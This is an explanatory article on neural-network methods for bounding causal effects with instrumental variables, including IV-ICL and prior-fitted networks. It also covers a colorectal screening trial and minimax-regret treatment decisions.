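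The published equations suggest a different explanation. A sixth of people don't take the treatment at the instrument's highest value, and a sixth do take it at the lowest. In one model that fits the data, a sixth of people never take the treatment and a sixth always take it. In that model, the data don't show the first group's outcomes with treatment or the second group's outcomes without it. If these could lie anywhere in the outcome's range, from −2 to 4.5, the interval should be 2 × 1/6 × 6.5 ≈ 2.2 wide and run from about 1.4 to 3.6, which is close to what Autobounds found.

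The neural interval is only 0.75 wide, so it leaves out most of the effects that are compatible with the data, probably because the search stopped short of the extremes. The steepness limit could also explain some of this, but it was loose. Each layer had a limit of 8, so three layers allow a slope of up to 8³ = 512, steep enough for the spike in the earlier dose example. The intervals contained the true effect in this simulation, but if a different model had produced the same data with an effect of 2, they would typically not have contained it. Checking an interval against one true effect is therefore a weak test, including in the 2022 experiments with continuous variables.

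### A comparison against exact bounds

Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the distance from each computed bound to the correct one. For each of four discrete settings, they generated ten random datasets of a million samples each, so sampling error was negligible. Two settings have an instrument, with either two or three values for the instrument and the outcome. The third adds a proxy variable to the binary instrument graph, and the fourth adds an intermediate variable between the treatment and the outcome. The table gives the average errors in the upper and lower bounds.

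| Setting | Autobounds | Hu and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary instrument | 0, 0 | 0.135, 0.087 | 0.105, 0.159 | 0.020, 0.011 |
| Three-valued instrument | 0, 0 | 0.154, 0.125 | 0.191, 0.162 | 0.018, 0.010 |
| Proxy | 0.033, 0.020 | 0.093, 0.107 | 0.067, 0.077 | 0.032, 0.026 |
| Intermediate variable | 0.136, 0.171 | 0.056, 0.037 | 0.128, 0.099 | 0.020, 0.021 |

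Autobounds is exact in the two instrument settings, so neural networks can't improve on its accuracy there. They are useful when the exact computation doesn't finish, as happened in the other two settings. After tuning, the adversarial method had a lower average error than Tan and colleagues' method in three of the four settings, although some of the differences are within the standard errors.

The new method minimizes the misfit to the data plus λ times the effect. A positive λ pushes the effect down towards its lower bound, and a negative λ pushes it up towards its upper bound. Suppose moving the effect a distance s beyond its true bound adds ks² to the misfit. The move also lowers the λ term by |λ|s, so the sum is smallest when s = |λ|/(2k), which makes the overshoot proportional to |λ|. On each side of zero, Zhu and colleagues train networks at four small values of λ, fit a straight line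 to the resulting effects, and take its value at λ = 0 as the bound. This works if the solutions change smoothly with λ and the training finds the best ones.

In one example with a three-valued instrument, the correct interval was −0.427 to 0.361. The trained networks alone gave −0.450 to 0.388, and extrapolation narrowed this to −0.430 to 0.363. Extrapolation removed most of the error, but the networks alone were already within 0.03 of each bound. Much of the advantage over the other neural methods probably comes from another change, which is calculating the probability of every possible record directly instead of comparing generated samples with real ones. Zhu and colleagues can do this because the variables are discrete.

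They also varied the width of the networks from 16 to 1,024 units on a single dataset. Tan and colleagues' method became less accurate as the networks widened, as did the adversarial method, even though wider networks can represent more models and so should find better bounds. The α in Tan and colleagues' method stayed near 0.13 at every width, and the final multiplier on the fit varied from 0.2 to 37 with no clear pattern. Zhu and colleagues blame unstable training and sensitivity to the settings, and note that a positive α tends to make the bounds too wide.

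The 2022 method uses the same kind of multiplier, so it may have similar problems. But Zhu and colleagues didn't run the 2022 code, which sets α differently and takes extremes over several runs. All their data were discrete, and every treatment in Tan and colleagues' experiments was binary, so neither group tested the slope-based search for continuous doses. The evidence for that search still comes from the 2022 simulations.

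## The 2026 successor and the use of bounds in clinical decisions

The 2022 method trains new networks for every dataset, and each search can stop short of the true extremes. *IV-ICL* (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with one network trained in advance on simulated data. Given a new dataset, the network returns a probability distribution over the average effect in less than two seconds, and two quantiles of that distribution serve as the bounds. Krishnan is the last author of both papers.

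IV-ICL requires an instrument, and both the instrument and the treatment must be binary. It therefore doesn't replace the 2022 method for continuous doses or for other causal graphs.

### Learning from simulated datasets

IV-ICL is a prior-data fitted network, a transformer trained on many simulated datasets to output a posterior distribution for a new dataset in a single pass. A posterior combines the data with a prior, which is how plausible each system was before the data were seen. Here the prior is a program that generates datasets. At each training step, the program draws a random system, simulates a dataset from it and calculates the true effect. The network is then adjusted to give that effect a higher probability.

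The group first applied this idea to causal effects in *CausalPFN* (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025), which assumes that the records include every common cause of the treatment and the outcome. They proved that the ideal posterior's average converges to the true effect if and only if the prior contains only systems with identifiable effects. They therefore excluded all other systems from the simulations, whereas IV-ICL deliberately includes them.

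An independent test of CausalPFN shows how much these networks can depend on their training data. In *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 datasets of 200 patients, based on records from a trial about pancreatitis after an endoscopic procedure. The simulations had no hidden confounding, so CausalPFN's main assumption held. Even so, its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 76.3% of the time, compared with 94.9% for a standard weighting method that used logistic regression. Removing the bias from CausalPFN's estimates raised its coverage to only 84.7%, so the intervals were also too narrow.

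For IV-ICL, the simulation program first generates a table of covariates and an instrument that depends only on them. It then gives each person a probability for each of the sixteen response types that Balke and Pearl used. These probabilities determine the average effect, so training needs no formula for the bounds. Balazadeh and colleagues trained the network on about 67 million simulated datasets, which took 69.5 hours on one graphics processor. The network divides the range of possible effects, from −1 to 1, into 1,024 bins and outputs a probability for each. The bounds are the 0.5% and 99.5% quantiles of this distribution.

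### Why the distribution stays wide

Many simulated datasets look alike but come from systems with different effects. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the true effect, so it is very large when that probability is close to zero.

Suppose that, among similar datasets, half have an effect of −0.2 and half an effect of 0.4. A network has a lower average loss if it gives each value a probability of 50% (0.69) than if it gives 99% to one value and 1% to the other (2.31).

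Variational inference, a common way to approximate a posterior, measures error in the opposite direction from IV-ICL's loss. It fits a simpler distribution, often a bell curve, and penalizes it for putting probability where the posterior has little, but much less for missing part of the posterior. If the posterior has narrow peaks at −0.2 and 0.4, the best bell curve by this measure covers only one of them. Under IV-ICL's loss, the best bell curve covers both, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Variational inference's measure is called exclusive Kullback–Leibler divergence, and IV-ICL's is called inclusive Kullback–Leibler divergence.

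Balazadeh and colleagues compared IV-ICL with a Bayesian method that uses variational inference. On ten synthetic datasets, the Bayesian method's intervals never contained the whole identified set, so its validity was 0.00. On data from a job-training trial, its validity was 0.25. IV-ICL scored 1.00 on both. Balazadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss, but the two methods also use different priors, and a prior alone can make a posterior too narrow.

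In the hospital example, let a be the recovery rate that the untreated patients would have had on the drug, and b the rate that the treated patients would have had without it. The ATE is then 0.1 + 0.5(a − b). If the prior makes all values of a and b between 0 and 1 equally likely, the ATE's 0.5% and 99.5% quantiles are −0.35 and 0.55, close to the ends of the identified set, −0.4 and 0.6.

Now suppose the records divide the patients into 50 equal groups with the same observed recovery rates, and the prior gives each group its own independent a and b. The identified set stays the same, but high and low values average out across the groups, so the interval shrinks to between 0.03 and 0.17. The interval now excludes zero, although the data don't rule out a zero effect. Adding patients to the same 50 groups wouldn't correct this.

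To guard against this problem, IV-ICL's simulation program applies a shared random shift to everyone's type probabilities, so that the average effects in the simulated datasets spread widely between −1 and 1.

### Turning trials into test data

A randomized trial gives a good estimate of the average effect but contains no confounding for a method to overcome. Balazadeh and colleagues add the confounding artificially, starting from a trial with equal numbers in each arm:

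1. They hide some of the covariates. In the job-training trial, these are the participants' earnings in 1974 and 1975.
2. They draw an artificial instrument for each participant, using only the covariates that remain visible.
3. They draw an artificial treatment, with a probability that depends on the instrument and on both the visible and the hidden covariates.
4. They keep only the participants whose artificial treatment matches their real one, along with their real outcomes.

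Suppose a participant has an 80% chance of the artificial treatment. The trial assigned the real treatment with probability 0.5, so the chance of a match is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. This chance is the same for everyone, so the remaining participants are a random half of the trial and the average effect doesn't change. But among the remaining participants who had an 80% chance of the artificial treatment, 80% received the real one. Treatment now depends on the hidden earnings, which creates the confounding.

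The test uses real outcomes, which makes it more realistic than a full simulation. But the instrument is valid by construction, so the test can't show what happens when an analyst chooses a bad one.

### Do the intervals cover the identified set?

The two trials are the National Supported Work job-training programme, which Balazadeh and colleagues call Jobs, and STAR, a study of class sizes in Tennessee. On Jobs, IV-ICL was the only method whose intervals always contained the trial's effect. Their average width was 0.439 of the outcome's range, compared with 0.541 for the plug-in estimator, which puts estimated probabilities into the Balke–Pearl formulas.

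The main comparison on STAR is between reading scores in small and regular classes. The correlation between instrument and treatment was about 0.29 for the weak instrument and 0.89 for the strong one. The last row of the table is an estimate based on these correlations, as explained below.

| Width as a share of the outcome's range | Weak instrument | Strong instrument |
|---|---|---|
| IV-ICL | 0.232 | 0.044 |
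| Plug-in estimator | 0.661 | 0.103 |
| Bayesian method with variational inference | 0.084 | 0.148 |
| Identified set | about 0.71 | about 0.11 |

The intervals from IV-ICL and the plug-in estimator contained the trial's effect in every run. Balazadeh and colleagues interpret a narrower interval as a sign that a method extracts more information from the instrument, but the instrument limits how narrow a valid interval can be.

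If about half the students have each value of the instrument and about half are in small classes, a correlation of 0.29 means the instrument raises the share in small classes by about 29 percentage points. The other 71% could all be students whose class type doesn't depend on the instrument. By the same reasoning as for Tan and colleagues' test with a continuous outcome, the identified set then covers about 0.71 of the outcome's range. The plug-in estimator's interval is close to this width, but IV-ICL's is only a third as wide.

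IV-ICL's intervals on STAR therefore leave out most of the effects compatible with the data. The extra precision probably comes from the prior. It may be reasonable to consider the extreme effects unlikely, but the intervals are then Bayesian judgments about plausible effects rather than bounds.

Whether an interval contains the trial's effect is as weak a test here as in the earlier simulations. In another STAR comparison, between regular classes with and without a teacher's aide, the Bayesian method's intervals with the weak instrument were only about 0.07 wide and also contained the trial's effect in every run.

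The simulations are more encouraging. On the ten synthetic datasets, where the exact bounds are known, IV-ICL's intervals always contained the whole identified set. But ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%, and the test data were generated much like the training data. In separate simulations with continuous outcomes, the average width of IV-ICL's 90% intervals was 0.36 to 0.45 of the outcome's range, depending on the sample size. The equations for the simplest of these systems imply an identified set about 0.4 wide, so IV-ICL's intervals aren't always too narrow.

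Balazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees valid intervals when real data differ from the training simulations. An analyst with a single real dataset has no direct way to check how well the prior fits.

### A prior that includes every discrete model

In *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, Bellot and Dhir (2026) try to remove this dependence by using a prior that includes every possible system. When all the recorded variables are discrete, a finite number of response types can represent any such system. Eight types are enough for a yes-or-no treatment that affects a yes-or-no outcome, with a hidden common cause. The prior chooses a causal graph at random and then random shares for the types, so every possible system has some weight.

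They prove that, with unlimited data, the network's posterior converges to the prior restricted to the models that reproduce the data. The full range of this posterior is the identified set. The theorem assumes that the network is flexible enough and trained successfully.

The theorem also shows why the prior continues to matter, since the data determine which effects are possible but only the prior determines how probability is divided among them. Any interval that cuts off the tails therefore excludes part of the identified set. In the hospital example, with all values of a and b equally likely, the 95% interval is −0.29 to 0.49 however many patients there are. The 100% interval isn't a practical solution, because a network of this kind normally gives every bin at least a tiny probability.

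A second theorem states that a 95% credible set constructed for the identified set will cover the whole identified set about 95% of the time. Quantiles of a posterior over effects don't have this property, as the hospital example shows.

Bellot and Dhir mainly tested the network on systems with two binary variables. With 400 records, its intervals were 0.63 wide on average, the same as those from a slower sampling algorithm. The network took 25 milliseconds and the sampling algorithm took 1.5 seconds. In a test with a binary instrument, the network's 95% intervals were 0.467 wide on average, compared with 0.601 for the sampling algorithm. Bellot and Dhir don't report the average width of the exact bounds, so it isn't clear whether the narrower intervals are more accurate or leave out the ends of the exact range.

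### Bounds in a real screening trial

Balazadeh and colleagues (2022) motivate bounds with the example of an oncologist. They suggest that knowing a drug substantially reduces the risk of progression may be enough to justify prescribing it, even if the exact size of the effect is unknown. This is reasonable, but bounds on an average effect don't establish whether to prescribe the drug to a particular patient, because a drug that helps on average can still harm some types of patient.

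They advise caution in high-risk settings such as healthcare, as they do with nonlinear data, because the method may sometimes give incorrect bounds. Neither of the group's two bounding papers tests its method on patient data. The 2022 paper uses simulations and spam emails, and the IV-ICL paper uses simulations and data on job training and class sizes.

Krishnan's public comments on medical AI are more general. In CTV News' *Toronto scientist gets big award to study artificial intelligence in health care*, which doesn't mention bounds, he called for a discussion of how to reduce the potential harms of these AI tools and said that regulation in health care had been "playing catch-up".

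Medical researchers have used bounds to analyze trials in which some patients didn't follow their assigned treatment. Swanson, Holme and colleagues (2015), in *Bounding the per-protocol effect in randomized trials*, analyzed a Norwegian trial of colorectal cancer screening with 98,792 participants. About two thirds of the people randomly invited to a single examination of the lower bowel attended, and nobody in the control group could get the screening. The random invitation serves as the instrument, provided it affected cancer risk only through screening. This assumption could fail if the invitation letter itself led people to change their habits.

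Among participants aged 55 to 64, 1.4% of the control group developed colorectal cancer within ten years, which gives the risk without screening. In the invited group, 0.7% attended and then developed cancer, and 35.2% didn't attend. If everyone had attended, the risk would therefore have been between 0.7% and 35.9%. Screening thus changes the risk by between −0.7 and +34.5 percentage points.

For both age groups combined, the range is −0.6 to +37.0 points. Swanson and colleagues conclude that the bounds show the largest possible benefit but can't rule out harm. The upper end is implausible because it requires that screening would have given cancer to every non-attender, when only 1.5% of the older non-attenders developed it without screening.

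The trial identifies the effect among people who attend when invited. In the older group, screening reduced these people's risk by 0.3 percentage points. For a doctor advising a patient who is willing to attend, this estimate is more useful than bounds that include people who would refuse.

Bounds can also be more informative than this. *Instrumental variable methods for a binary outcome* reports that in a trial of surgery for macular holes, a defect of the retina, bounds gave a narrower range of uncertainty than the other methods at three and six months. *Embracing Uncertainty*, a 2021 article by Mullahy, Manski and colleagues that Bellot and Dhir cite, is about the value of partial identification in public health and clinical research.

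### From an interval to a decision

If a valid interval excludes zero, it shows whether the treatment improves or worsens this outcome on average. A more precise estimate wouldn't change that, though side effects and costs may still matter.

When the interval includes zero, the decision depends on how the decision-maker handles the uncertainty. In the hospital example, where the ATE lies between −0.4 and 0.6, someone who considers only the worst outcome would treat nobody, while someone who considers every value equally likely would treat everyone, because the average is 0.1.

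Manski has proposed a third rule, called minimax regret. Regret is the difference between the result of a decision and the best possible result. Suppose the hospital treats a share s of its patients. If the true effect is 0.6, it should have treated everyone, and the regret is 0.6(1 − s). If the effect is −0.4, it should have treated nobody, and the regret is 0.4s. The rule minimizes the larger of these two regrets, which happens when they are equal, at s = 0.6. The hospital therefore treats 60% of its patients, with a maximum regret of 0.24, compared with 0.4 if it treats everyone and 0.6 if it treats nobody.

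The main ethical objection is that patients with the same condition would get different treatments for no medical reason. A health service can spread its risk across a population, but a doctor has to do what seems best for each patient, and patients may refuse to let chance decide. In practice, a hospital would also need a way to enforce the split. If it assigns the treatment at random, it is effectively running a trial, which requires consent and oversight, but the results would narrow the interval for later patients.

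The rule is also very sensitive to the ends of the interval. The table shows the rule applied to three intervals for the older group in the Norwegian trial. The first is the published interval, and the other two follow from the trial's counts under stronger assumptions about the people who didn't attend.

| Assumption about non-attenders | Change in ten-year cancer risk, in percentage points | Share to screen |
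|---|---|---|
| None | −0.7 to +34.5 | 2% |
| Screening would at most double their risk | −0.7 to +0.4 | 68% |
| Screening would not increase their risk | −0.7 to −0.2 | 100% |

With no assumption about non-attenders, the rule would screen almost nobody, because the interval would allow for an outcome no doctor would consider possible. An interval that is too narrow leads to the opposite mistake. In the hospital example with 50 groups, the interval of 0.03 to 0.17 would lead the hospital to treat everyone, even though, based on its records, doing so could lower the recovery rate by 40 percentage points.
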